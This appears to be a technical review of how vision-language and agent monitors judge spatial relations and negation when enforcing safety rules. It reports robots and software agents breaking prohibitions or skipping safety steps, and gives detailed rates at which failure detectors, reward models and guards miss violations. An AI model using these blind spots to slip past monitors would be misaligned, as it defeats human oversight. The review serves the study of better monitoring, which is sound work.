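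A cup on a shelf behind the laptop appears higher in the picture, so an evaluator that relies on the flat image would report it as above the laptop and raise a false alarm. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. One category is mistaking overlap in the picture for a relation in space. Perceptual errors of all kinds made up 53% of the total.

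### Left of the robot, from two sides

"Left" and "right" depend on a reference frame, the viewpoint from which someone takes directions. Suppose the rule is "do not put the knife to the left of the robot". The robot faces the camera across a table, and the knife lies 30 cm from it, towards the right-hand edge of the picture. Put the robot at 0 on a horizontal axis and count rightwards in the picture as positive, so the knife is at +30. Multiplying this by the direction of "left" gives a positive number if the knife is on the left:

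camera's view: left is −1, so 30 × (−1) = −30, and the robot obeyed the rule

robot's view: left is +1, so 30 × (+1) = +30, and the robot broke the rule

If the robot had its back to the camera, left and right would be the same from both views, so a test that includes only that arrangement can't show which frame an evaluator uses. If the robot turns while it works, a knife that stays in place can end up on the robot's other side.

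"In front of" has the same ambiguity. It can mean closer to the viewer, or ahead of someone in the direction they face. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) points out that captions collected from the web follow no single convention, so models trained on them receive mixed examples. An operator can avoid the problem by writing "on the robot's own left-hand side".

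### How near is "near"?

Suppose an operator forbids a robot to bring a blade near a person's hand, and by "near" means within 10 cm. An evaluator that takes "near" to mean within 15 cm will give a false alarm at 12 cm. Even an evaluator with the right threshold will make mistakes at distances close to 10 cm, because it has to estimate the distance. The last column of the table assumes that the errors in its estimates are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 cm.

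| True distance | "Near" is within 10 cm | "Near" is within 15 cm | Chance of a wrong verdict at 10 cm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 cm | Violation | Violation | 2% |
| 8 cm | Violation | Violation | 25% |
| 12 cm | Complies | Violation | 25% |
| 20 cm | Complies | Complies | Under 0.1% |

The operator could have the evaluator flag anything it estimates at under 15 cm. This would cut the chance of missing a blade at 8 cm from 25% to 1%, but the evaluator would also flag a permitted blade at 12 cm about 84% of the time.

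The rule also has to specify where to measure from. If a 20 cm knife points straight at the hand and its centre is 12 cm away, its tip is 2 cm away. Similarly, "stay out of the marked area" leaves unclear whether a robot with one wheel over the line has broken the rule.

### Photographs that differ only in the relation

Early tests often let models guess a relation from the objects, since mugs are usually on tables rather than under them. Kamath and colleagues removed this clue by photographing household objects in every arrangement. Their test, What'sUp, has 205 sets of four photographs, and one set shows the same mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of the same table. For each photograph, a model had to choose among four captions that differed only in the preposition.

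They tested 18 models on What'sUp and on two larger tests drawn from existing photographs, which offered two captions each.

| Model (2023) | What'sUp | Average of the three tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 31.0% | 41.8% |
| NegCLIP | 34.4% | 42.4% |
| XVLM, fine-tuned on COCO | 42.1% | 60.4% |
| BLIP, fine-tuned on VQAv2 | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| People | 100% | 98.8% |

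The fine-tuned BLIP nearly matched people on VQAv2, a large set of general questions about pictures, but it averaged 56% on the spatial tests, only 14 points above guessing. Some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every photograph.

As with negation, a shortage of examples may be part of the cause. Common spatial prepositions appeared in only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, and readers could often guess them without the picture, as in "a house above water". But further training on captions with more prepositions, or with deliberately swapped ones, didn't help much.

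### Types of relation, and several at once

*Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Tumu, Shinde and Kordjamshidi, 2025) tested whether models could draw a box around the object a phrase described, such as "the brown table that is to the left of the black cell phone". A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. The table shows accuracy on phrases with a single relation.

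| Type of relation | Phrases | Grounding DINO | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny | MGA-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place in the picture ("on the left") | 56 | 82.1% | 80.7% | 44.6% | 47.4% | 70.2% |
| Containment or contact ("in", "on") | 1,054 | 83.0% | 72.9% | 48.5% | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| Closeness ("near", "by") | 217 | 80.7% | 71.9% | 46.8% | 45.2% | 62.8% |
| Relative direction ("left of", "above") | 2,361 | 69.1% | 70.5% | 36.2% | 34.6% | 64.1% |
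| Path or movement ("through", "falling off") | 29 | 65.5% | 70.7% | 27.6% | 41.4% | 52.9% |

The first four models did better with "near" than with "left of" or "above", though the difference was small for Qwen2.5-VL. MGA-Net, a specialist model that records where each object's box lies relative to the others, did slightly better with relative directions than with "near". These results don't show that the models could apply a distance threshold, because they only had to pick the right object. Relations of path or movement were the hardest on average, but 29 phrases are too few to be sure.

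Phrases with several relations caused more errors. As the number of relations rose from one to three, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 67.8% for Grounding DINO, from 71.4% to 62.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 40.3% to 30.2% for LLaVA and from 42.5% to 11.1% for DeepSeek-VL2. MGA-Net, which splits a phrase into parts and works through the relations between objects, stayed at about 65%. Some of the drop comes from the pictures themselves, since accuracy also fell, from 60.5% to 55.0%, for an object detector that received only the object's name.

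A typical error was to meet one condition and ignore the other. Asked for the baseball player left of the helmet and right of home plate, most models marked a player who was left of the helmet but not right of home plate. Given the rule "do not touch the box that is behind the door and left of the heater", an evaluator that makes this error could monitor the wrong box.

Tumu and colleagues inspected 58 phrases containing "not" that every model had got wrong, such as one describing a fence as "not black" and "not to the left of the man". In 54 of them, at least one model had failed because it didn't recognise the negation. DeepSeek-VL2 made this error most often, followed by Grounding DINO, even though Grounding DINO had the highest accuracy overall. They suspect that Grounding DINO's text encoder, which comes from CLIP, is the cause. Because the sample included only phrases that every model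 had got wrong, these figures don't show how often negation causes errors in general.

### How text encoders lose the preposition

CLIP-type text encoders register a preposition where it stands in the sentence, but much of that information is missing from the sentence vector that they compare with the picture. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, showed this in four steps:

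1. They wrote captions of up to five short sentences, such as "A cup is on a table", from existing descriptions of pictures.
2. They changed one relation in each caption, for example from "on" to "beneath".
3. They trained a simple classifier to name the relation from the encoder's vectors, using only the original captions.
4. They checked whether the classifier named the new relation when given the changed captions.

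The score is the classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy expected by chance. The highest possible score is 0.938 with 16 relations and 0.917 in a repeat of the experiment with 12 colours.

| What the classifier received | Relations | Colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP's sentence vector | 0.070 | 0.312 |
| Average of CLIP's vectors for all the words | 0.093 | 0.309 |
| A plain count of the words | 0.372 | 0.332 |
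| CLIP's vectors for the changed word only | 0.930 | 0.917 |

The classifier named the new relation 99% of the time from the preposition's own vectors and 13% of the time from the sentence vector. A plain word count did better than the sentence vector, so encoding the sentence lost information that was in the text. Changing "on" to "beneath" barely moved the sentence vector, with a cosine of 0.992 between the two versions, compared with 0.943 for a change of colour.

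Compressing five sentences into one vector accounts for part of the loss. With only the edited sentence, the score for relations rose to 0.487, still about half of what a word count achieved. The 0.930 shows only that the encoder kept track of which word was there. When Garg and Shani swapped the objects, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", a classifier could tell the versions apart only 57.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Kang and colleagues had argued on geometric grounds that a single vector struggles with spatial relations, and these results show a similar weakness in trained encoders.

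The experiment edited only captions, so it can't show whether the image encoder records that the cup is beneath the table, or whether an evaluator would detect the change if the cup were moved. Kamath and colleagues have some evidence about pictures, from arithmetic on CLIP's image vectors. If CLIP represented "on" consistently, then taking the vector for a mug on a table, subtracting the vector for a mug under a table and adding the vector for a bowl under a table should give roughly the vector for a bowl on a table. This worked in 9% of cases for prepositions, compared with 61% for colours.

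The loss may also matter less to a multimodal judge. In LLaVA, the preposition's own vectors still identified it well, and LLaVA's language model can use them directly. A poor sentence vector also doesn't always lead to poor choices. SigLIP had the lowest relation score of the models tested, 0.038, but on another benchmark it chose the caption with the right relation 70.6% of the time, slightly more often than CLIP.

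### What frontier models can do now

*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed models a scene, described how one object would move, and asked about the result. Some questions were about left and right, and others were about whether two objects would be within a certain number of centimetres of each other. Some scenes came from real videos of robots working at tables, and others were simulated rooms in a house.

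| | Left/right, real | Distance threshold, real | All questions, real | Left/right, simulated | Distance threshold, simulated | All questions, simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum reasoning) | 95.0% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 60.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (low reasoning) | 93.3% | 84.6% | 85.3% | 90.5% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low reasoning) | 61.9% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 63.2% | 47.6% |
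| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 64.1% | 59.8% | 50.4% | 57.5% | 53.6% | 44.6% |
| People | 86.7% | 81.0% | 77.2% | 86.7% | 46.7% | 64.2% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 37.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |

An evaluator usually has a picture of the result and doesn't need to imagine the movement. When Liu and colleagues showed the models the real scene after the move, GPT-6 Astra answered about 93% of the questions correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 about 90%. Both models already did better than the twelve volunteers, so the remaining gap is between the models and perfect accuracy.

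The gap is much larger in the simulated rooms, where GPT-6 Astra got about 40% of the questions wrong. Showing the result didn't help there. The models handled left and right well, but both they and people had trouble estimating distances in a rendered picture.

Safety rules could be harder than the real-scene questions. Liu and colleagues left out cases too close to a threshold to measure reliably, which an evaluator is most likely to misjudge. They also gave the width of a visible object for scale, and they located objects by their centres, which would miss the problem of the knife's tip. Directions followed the camera's view, as in What'sUp, so the scores don't show whether a model would switch to the robot's view when a rule required it. But some apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, which relies on estimated depths.

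Training can improve distance judgement. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on distance thresholds in real scenes rose from 48.9% to 80.0% after it trained only on simulated rooms. Frontier models have also improved quickly at spotting assembly mistakes, a task that resembles inspection. GPT-6 Astra identifies such mistakes in photographs of IKEA furniture about 80% of the time, up from 28% for the best model in November 2025, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

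### Spatial errors by judges

Elfatairy and colleagues found that judges agree with people less about spatial relations than about colours. In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro check 480 generated images against lists of short statements, all phrased positively. It agreed with human labels on 94.5% of the checks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. The checks cover objects, their properties and written labels as well as relations, so agreement on spatial relations alone could be higher or lower.

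Across all the checks, the judge caught 80.2% of the faults that people had marked, and 92.1% of the faults it reported were real. When Yu and colleagues reran the judge with the same settings, it caught only 74.4%. People don't always agree about these checks either, as five annotators were unanimous on 83% of a sample.

A well-written account of a scene can also mislead a judge. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes examples of judges such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B giving high scores to fluent answers that got the positions, colours or numbers of objects wrong. An evaluator that reads a robot's report, "I placed the cup beside the laptop", could make the same mistake even if it also sees the photograph. Spatial errors aren't necessarily the hardest for judges to find, though. *VIABLE* (2026) planted single errors, including wrong positions, in answers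 meant for visually impaired people. The types it singles out as persistently difficult include omissions and contradictions but not spatial errors.

A second judge won't help where all models fail. Before *HumanSightBench* (2026) added GPT-6 Astra to its comparison, eight models had all failed the same 16% of its visual questions in three attempts each. The remaining difficulties include understanding space, tracking objects and reading text.

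Models sometimes get even easy visual questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text.

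That category covers counting and naming colours as well as spatial judgement. One question asks how many coffee mugs "in the forefront" of a picture do not have steam rising from them. To get the answer, four, a model has to judge position, apply "not" and count, so a wrong number could come from an error in any of the three.

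## Do monitors catch robots and agents that break a prohibition?

Many robot monitors miss violations because they track how well the robot is working but don't check whether the task is allowed. Monitors for software agents catch most violations of written rules, but in one 2026 test even the better ones let through 8% to 17% of violating attempts.

### A robot that carries out the forbidden task

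Srivastava and Aqlan tested the open robot model OpenVLA in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. All ten share the same scene, so only the instruction indicates which one the robot should do. Software checked at every step whether the robot had reached any of the ten goals, so it also detected when the robot completed a task nobody had requested.

With plain instructions, the robot completed the requested task in 78% of 352 runs. Another 120 runs used prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". The robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of them (79%) and stalled in the other 25.

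| Phrasing | Forbidden task carried out |
| --- | --- |
| "not" | 27 of 30 |
| "do not" | 27 of 30 |
| "don't" | 12 of 20 |
| "never" | 13 of 20 |
| "you must not" | 16 of 20 |

The 25 stalls are weak evidence that the robot obeyed, because it also stalled in 22% of the runs with plain instructions. In 92 pairs of runs matched on task and starting position, it did the task 81 times under the plain instruction and 76 times under the prohibition. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. The lower rates for "don't" and "never" come from only 20 runs each.

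A bare prohibition gives the robot no task, and robot models are bad at staying still without one. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave an empty instruction to six models from five other families in the same set of tasks. All six started moving in every run, and five completed some task in 31% to 94% of runs. Adding "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them, and three completed unrequested tasks more often. Jang and colleagues point out that the training demonstrations always pair an instruction with a movement, so the models never see an example of staying still.

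This could explain why OpenVLA moved at all, but not why it chose the forbidden task over the other nine, so the words after "not" evidently still influenced which task it chose.

Negation also causes trouble when the instruction includes a task to perform. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added negated remarks about irrelevant objects to ordinary instructions. A fine-tuned version of the robot model π0 moved to the right object in 99.0% of runs on the original tasks and 71.9% on the tasks with negation. Its success rate fell from 47.6% to 22.2%.

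### Why the monitors failed

Srivastava and Aqlan tested several monitors on the first 60 steps of each run. Two were failure detectors, which are meant to warn that a robot is about to fail at its task. One of these measured the model's uncertainty about its next movement. It flagged 21% of the runs in which the robot did the forbidden task and 19% of those in which it stalled, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a violation. The model's uncertainty can be just as low when the task is forbidden.

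The other detector predicted success from the model's internal state. For the prohibitions, Srivastava and Aqlan had it raise an alarm when it expected the robot to succeed at the forbidden task, but it flagged only 7% of the runs with prohibitions. They had set the alarm thresholds to flag about 10% of ordinary compliant runs, so a forbidden run that looks like any other successful run would rarely trigger an alarm.

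A third monitor, the goal probe, did take the rule into account. It used a simple classifier to read from the model's internal state which of the ten tasks the robot was pursuing, and compared the answer with the rule:

score = log(probability of the likeliest forbidden outcome) − log(probability of the likeliest allowed outcome)

The monitor raised an alarm if the score stayed above a threshold for ten steps. It flagged all 95 violations, but also all 25 stalls. The classifier gave similar readings for "put the bowl on the stove" and "not put the bowl on the stove", so it reflected the goal named in the instruction regardless of what the robot did. A rule that raised an alarm whenever the instruction contained "not" would have done equally well.

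Some of the 25 alarms may have been reasonable, since a robot that stalled on its way to the stove could have been attempting the forbidden task. The robot never completed a different, permitted task after a prohibition, so the test included no clear case of obedience on which to check the probe.

The goal probe was more useful when the instruction changed partway through a run. The robot followed the new instruction in 35% of 285 such runs. Of the runs in which the robot didn't follow it, the probe flagged 88%, the success detector 46% and the uncertainty detector 39%. The probe also flagged 13% of the runs in which the robot did follow the new instruction.

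Part of the probe's success came from differences between tasks, because the robot always followed some task changes and never followed others. But even within a single pair of tasks, 88% of the time the probe gave a higher score to a run that ignored the change than to one that followed it, compared with 76% for a rule based only on when the change came. Another classifier did about as well using only the camera image and the instruction, so such a monitor may not need access to the robot model's internal state.

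These results all come from one model in one simulated scene. None of the instructions used to fine-tune OpenVLA contained a negation, so a model with different training might obey more often. Each prohibition also banned a whole task, whereas many safety rules restrict how a robot does a permitted task.

### Rewards that rise during a failure

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) includes an instruction of that second kind, to lift a lid and put it on the table "without colliding with the bowl". In the paper's video, the lid hits the bowl. Three reward models, which score a robot's behaviour for training or evaluation, all kept giving the robot higher scores as the video went on.

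One of the three, ReWind, shows how this can happen. For a successful demonstration lasting T steps, its training target is:

reward at step t = t / T

The model therefore learns to recognise how far along the task looks. It also trains on artificial failures, made by shuffling or otherwise altering successful runs, which it should score 0. Neither kind of example teaches it what a real collision looks like or how much a collision should lower the score.

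Tian and colleagues also compared the models' scores with human rankings of real robot runs. The models put two runs in the right order 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. People ranked the runs on every aspect of performance, so these figures don't show how often the models missed a violation.

Written descriptions of failures did little to improve the scores of GVL, a method that used GPT-5 as the judge here. Adding videos of failures improved its ranking accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of a failed run improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains could be smaller on other tasks. The small effect of written descriptions suggests that GPT-5's main difficulty was connecting a description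 of a fault to what happens in a video.

Evaluator models can score failures too high and successes too low. In one run in *RoboReward* (2026), the robot ended up holding a toy monkey above a towel without clearly placing it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave that run 5 out of 5, but gave only 2 out of 5 to a run that successfully opened a drawer. The newer reward model in *Robometer* (2026) seems less inclined to reward failures. In the paper's examples, its estimate of progress falls after the robot drops or spills something, and stays low when the robot smoothly carries out the wrong task. These are selected examples, so they don't give an error rate.

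### Guards for software agents

Software agents leave written records, so their monitors don't have to interpret video. Wen and colleagues, whose benchmark showed that the Llama Guard models' verdicts were lopsided, also trained a guardrail, PolicyGuard-4B. It receives a rule, the type of website and a list of actions such as "Click link 'My Account'", and answers "violation" or "no violation".

PolicyGuard-4B was right in 90.1% of cases, about the same as the much larger Llama 3.3 70B (90.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (89.8%). These scores may be close to the highest the labels can reliably measure, because another language model produced most of the labels, and people who rechecked 287 of them agreed with 89.8% of those.

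Wen and colleagues analysed 1,091 errors on the 12,000 test cases and found that 90.3% were missed violations. This means that the model missed about 19% of all violations but wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of compliant cases. In a sample of 100 errors, common problems included:

- overlooking rules that forbid scrolling under certain conditions;
- confusing a click on a text box with typing in it;
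- failing to notice that a required final confirmation was missing.

PolicyGuard-4B also checked a web agent's actions before they took effect. It blocked 72% of the violating actions and made the agent try again. The share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%, so blocking a violation evidently doesn't ensure that the agent goes on to complete the task within the rules.

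*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on rules such as "Each transfer must not exceed $500". Every violation used a tool the agent was allowed to use, so a guard had to check amounts, records and circumstances. The table shows how often at least one violating action got through and how often the system blocked or refused a compliant request.

| System | Violating attempts let through | Compliant requests blocked |
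| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent without the rules (Claude Sonnet 5) | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agent with the rules in its prompt (Claude Sonnet 5) | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna as guard | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Giving Claude Sonnet 5 the rules was enough to prevent most violations, but prohibitions had no detectable effect on OpenVLA. Adding a separate guard reduced violations further in only some cases, and GPT-6 Luna did worse than the agent on both measures.

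The guards could also flag an action for verification instead of blocking it. If the trained Qwen guard had blocked everything it flagged, it would have let through only 3.0% of violating attempts but stopped 12.5% of compliant requests. False alarms were much more common on another benchmark with longer records of about 15 actions each, where the same guard flagged 12 of 18 compliant records.

### Language, perception or the wrong measurement?

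The clearest language failure in these studies occurred in the robot itself. OpenVLA's internal state registered "not", but the word didn't change which task the robot did. The goal probe had the same problem because it relied on that internal state.

Language seems to explain far fewer of the errors on agent records. Shang and colleagues reviewed the PolicyGuard test set and kept the 4,640 cases where they could reach a decision from the information shown and that decision matched the label. The untrained Qwen guard missed only 4 of 1,090 violations (0.4%) in these cases, compared with 505 of about 5,087 (9.9%) in the full set. A guard that couldn't read prohibitions would have missed many of the clear violations too, so most of its apparent misses must come from missing evidence, doubtful labels or cases that are hard to decide. The selection may also have removed some difficult wording,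 so some misses could still be language errors.

Sometimes the record a monitor reads doesn't contain the evidence it needs to catch a violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look acceptable but break a rule because of facts the agent can't see. For example, an email may look harmless unless the monitor knows that the recipient has left the company. Even a monitor that better understood "do not email former staff" would miss this violation without access to the personnel file.

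When a model gives full marks to a toy held above a towel, faulty perception is the more likely cause. The cause is harder to identify with the lid and the bowl, because a reward model may have failed to detect the collision or may have detected it but given it too little weight. Tian and colleagues argue that missing sensors can't be the whole explanation, since people can judge the runs without touch or force readings. Asking the model whether the lid touched the bowl would help distinguish the two causes.

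Several monitors would fail even with perfect language understanding and perception because they measure confidence or task progress, and a robot can move confidently or make progress while breaking a rule. Guards that look only for forbidden actions also miss required safety steps that an agent leaves out. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) reports that the agent GLM-5.3 left out a required safety step in 56.9% of its runs and took a forbidden action in 30.0%. Another model assigned these labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

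### Enforcing the rule outside the instruction

Srivastava and Aqlan conclude that a system built on a model like OpenVLA should enforce prohibitions outside the instruction. The prohibition then holds even if the model treats "not X" as "X".

For physical movements, one option is a safety filter, which corrects each action before the robot carries it out. Suppose the rule is to keep a blade at least 10 cm from a person's hand. A programmer can define a safety margin h, and the filter then keeps it from becoming negative:

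h = distance from blade to hand − 10 cm

filtered action = the action closest to the proposed one that keeps h ≥ 0

The filter doesn't have to interpret words. *VLSA* (2025) adds such a filter to existing robot models without retraining them. In a real-world test from *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a distance-based filter steered a robot arm around a bottle, and the robot still completed its task.

But the filter's guarantee depends on accurate positions. If the camera system places the hand 5 cm too far away, the filter will permit a blade 5 cm from the hand. Corrections can also confuse the robot. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that they can push the robot model away from the behaviour in its training demonstrations, and proposes more varied demonstrations to prepare it for corrections.

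Jang and colleagues tested a simpler external check for cases where a robot should not start. It compares the model's first planned movements under the given instruction with those under an empty one. If they are nearly the same, the instruction has had little effect and the robot stays still. This worked for five of the six models, and wrongly stopped at most 5% of their runs with real instructions. For the sixth, π0.5, the check let through up to a third of the meaningless instructions and reduced success on real tasks from 96.0% to 73.5%. The check probably wouldn't stop OpenVLA from doing a forbidden task, because a prohibition that names the task would change the planned movements just as a command to do it would.

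For software agents, programs can check both individual actions and their order. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) translates written rules into formal conditions, such as "whenever the agent uses this file, it must have validated it earlier". A solver checks each proposed action against the record so far and blocks it if it would break a condition. On 152 labelled runs, the system caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It can't monitor what happens inside a script that the agent runs as a single step, and any mistake in translating a rule would affect every later verdict.

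Such enforcement reduces flexibility. Shang and colleagues note that a program can enforce a rule only after someone has encoded it, and only if the necessary facts are available before the action. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used fixed checks from the start for 16 of the 20 rules that a flight-booking agent had to follow. The other four, including the rule against disclosing internal pricing, initially relied partly on a language model's judgement. A rule such as "do not pressure the customer" would be much harder to encode than a $500 limit. A fixed check also can't make a sensible exception that its programmer didn't foresee.

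## Does training on negation repair the failure?

Training on negation makes models respond to "not" far more often, but most of the gains are on test items that closely resemble the training material. To help an evaluator, a fix must work on new wordings and in new domains without harming performance on positive statements. For image-text matching models, the methods that come closest to this leave the model unchanged and keep the word "not" out of its input. None of the researchers tested their fix on a model that was enforcing a rule.

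### Writing captions about what isn't there

Because ordinary captions rarely mention missing things, Alhamoud and colleagues generated captions that do. They started with CC12M, a public collection of about 10 million captioned pictures, and processed each picture in three steps:

1. The language model LLaMA 3.1 lists the objects in the caption and suggests others that would suit the scene but aren't mentioned.
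2. An object detector checks that the listed objects are in the picture and the suggested ones are not.
3. LLaMA 3.1 writes new captions that mention the absence.

They made NegBench's test captions in a similar way. One picture shows people making pies at a table near a wall hung with pots and pans. A fork would suit the scene but isn't there, so the new caption describes the pies, the person and the pans, and adds that "there's no fork".

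The first training set has three negated captions per picture, about 30 million in all. The second has four captions per picture, of which one is true and three are false. Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP on the first set with its usual objective, and then on both sets together:

total loss = α × usual CLIP loss + (1 − α) × multiple-choice loss

The multiple-choice loss is low when the true caption scores well above the three false ones. It addresses a gap in CLIP's original training, where a caption and its negated counterpart almost never appeared in the same batch. The table shows results on COCO photographs, where a retrieval counts as correct if the right picture is among the top five.

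| Extra training for CLIP | Retrieval, negated captions | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary CC12M captions | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on ordinary captions produced 6.5 of the 9.8 points that CLIP gained in retrieval, so about two-thirds of that gain had nothing to do with negation. The multiple-choice gain is better evidence that training on negation helps, because training on ordinary captions lowered that score. But Pokhrel and colleagues report that even the model that scored 54.4% overall was right just 33.2% of the time when the correct caption only denied something, compared with 25% for guessing.

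LLaMA 3.1 wrote the training captions and paraphrased the test captions, so these scores are weak evidence about performance on phrasings that people would use. Training on one set of negated captions also doesn't necessarily help with another. *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) tested NegationCLIP, which Park and colleagues had fine-tuned on different negated captions, on NegBench's COCO questions. It scored 29.8%, while the original CLIP of the same size scored 41.4%.

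### A second look at the retrieval gains

Retrieval scores count some suitable pictures as wrong, so Sammani and colleagues re-evaluated the fine-tuned models in March 2026. Their multimodal judge answered the same two positively phrased questions it had answered for plain CLIP. Alhamoud and colleagues' fine-tuned model is CLIP-CC12M.

| Model | Fits the rest of the caption | Also lacks the unwanted object | Second figure as a share of the first |
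| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| ConCLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| CLIP-CC12M | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |

CLIP-CC12M, which was trained on millions of negated captions, gained only 3.5 points on the joint score. NegCLIP gained 12.8 points, which Sammani and colleagues attribute to its more varied training data. NegCLIP's captions contrasted who did what to whom, which object was on the left, and what was present or absent, whereas CLIP-CC12M's data consisted mostly of negation.

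The last column suggests that NegCLIP did better because it found the right scene more often. Once it had found one, it avoided the unwanted object about as often as plain CLIP did. NegCLIP had also trained on COCO, the source of the test pictures, which could explain part of its lead.

The ranking changed on 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". CLIP-CC12M satisfied both conditions 53.1% of the time, compared with 46.0% for NegCLIP, 44.9% for CLIP and 30.7% for ConCLIP. ConCLIP gives nearly all negated captions the same vector, and when asked for a kitchen with no fridge, it returned pictures of toilets. It did no worse than CLIP on NegBench's long captions, so that benchmark alone wouldn't have exposed the problem.

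### Strengthening a signal CLIP already has

CLIP's text encoder already distinguishes negated captions from positive ones in its middle layers. Sammani and colleagues used this to steer the encoder without retraining it. They took 4,000 captions, had a language model negate them, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart at each layer. The classifier's weights define a direction w, scaled to length 1, that points from positive captions towards negated ones. When a query contains a negation, they shift the vector h that summarises the caption at each layer:

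new h = (1 − α) × h + α × ‖h‖ × w

The factor ‖h‖, the length of h, keeps the added part in proportion to h. The best value of α was 0.13, and larger values damaged the rest of the caption's meaning.

On the short queries, steering raised CLIP's score from 44.9% to 54.3%, about level with CLIP-CC12M, which needed 12 million training examples. CLIP-CC12M scored slightly higher than steered CLIP when two smaller judges did the scoring.

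It isn't obvious why this works, because w is the same whether the query excludes a cashier or a fridge. The later layers presumably combine the stronger negation signal with the name of the object. If so, swapping the excluded object should change which pictures the steered model avoids.

Sammani and colleagues also tried ten unusual requests, including "a book not made of paper". The steered model ranked a correct picture first for eight of them, plain CLIP for six, and the fine-tuned models, NegCLIP and CLIP-CC12M, for five each. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning overfits to familiar scenes, but the fine-tuned models trailed plain CLIP by only one request.

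### Scoring a region of the space

SpaceVLM doesn't require CLIP to encode "not" at all. A language model splits a caption such as "a dog but not on grass" into two positive ones, "a dog" and "grass", and CLIP converts them into vectors a and n. Suitable pictures should lie in the neighbourhood of a but outside the neighbourhood of n. The method scores pictures by how close they are to the middle of that region:

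d = [sin(r + θ/2) × a − sin(r − θ/2) × n] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between a and n, and r is the angular radius of each neighbourhood. Suppose "a dog" lies at 0°, "grass" at 30°, and r is 26°. The dog neighbourhood runs from −26° to 26° and the grass neighbourhood from 4° to 56°. The part of the dog neighbourhood outside the grass neighbourhood runs from −26° to 4°, so its middle is at −11°. The formula gives d = 1.31a − 0.38n, which points 11° further from "grass" than "a dog" does.

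With this scoring, CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 39.2% to 66.3% on COCO and from 37.9% to 81.1% on VOC2007. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues also applied the scoring to the medical model BiomedCLIP, whose accuracy on NegBench's negated X-ray questions rose from 45.5%, slightly worse than guessing, to 67.4%.

The method is described as training-free, which is true of CLIP itself, but the language model that splits the captions was fine-tuned on small parts of the COCO and VOC2007 benchmarks, and r was tuned for each dataset. Within the recommended range, the choice of r matters little, since accuracy varied by at most 3.1 points. The splitter could matter more when a policy uses constructions that were not in its training data.

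Like Kang and colleagues, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues argue that a single vector can't represent negation. Their proof shows that "not a cat" can't score well above zero with many unrelated pictures, but it doesn't rule out pictures of cats scoring well below zero. Their own method, SpaceVLM, ultimately compares each picture with a single vector, d.

### Finding the object and reversing the score

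A method that Pokhrel and colleagues published in November 2026 also splits the caption, using a small model trained on synthetic text from outside the benchmarks. For "a kitchen with no toaster", it matches pictures against "a kitchen" and then lowers the score of those that seem to contain a toaster. A caption that consists only of a denial has no positive part to match, so the method reverses the evidence for the object around a reference value c:

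score for "no chair" = 2c − evidence for a chair

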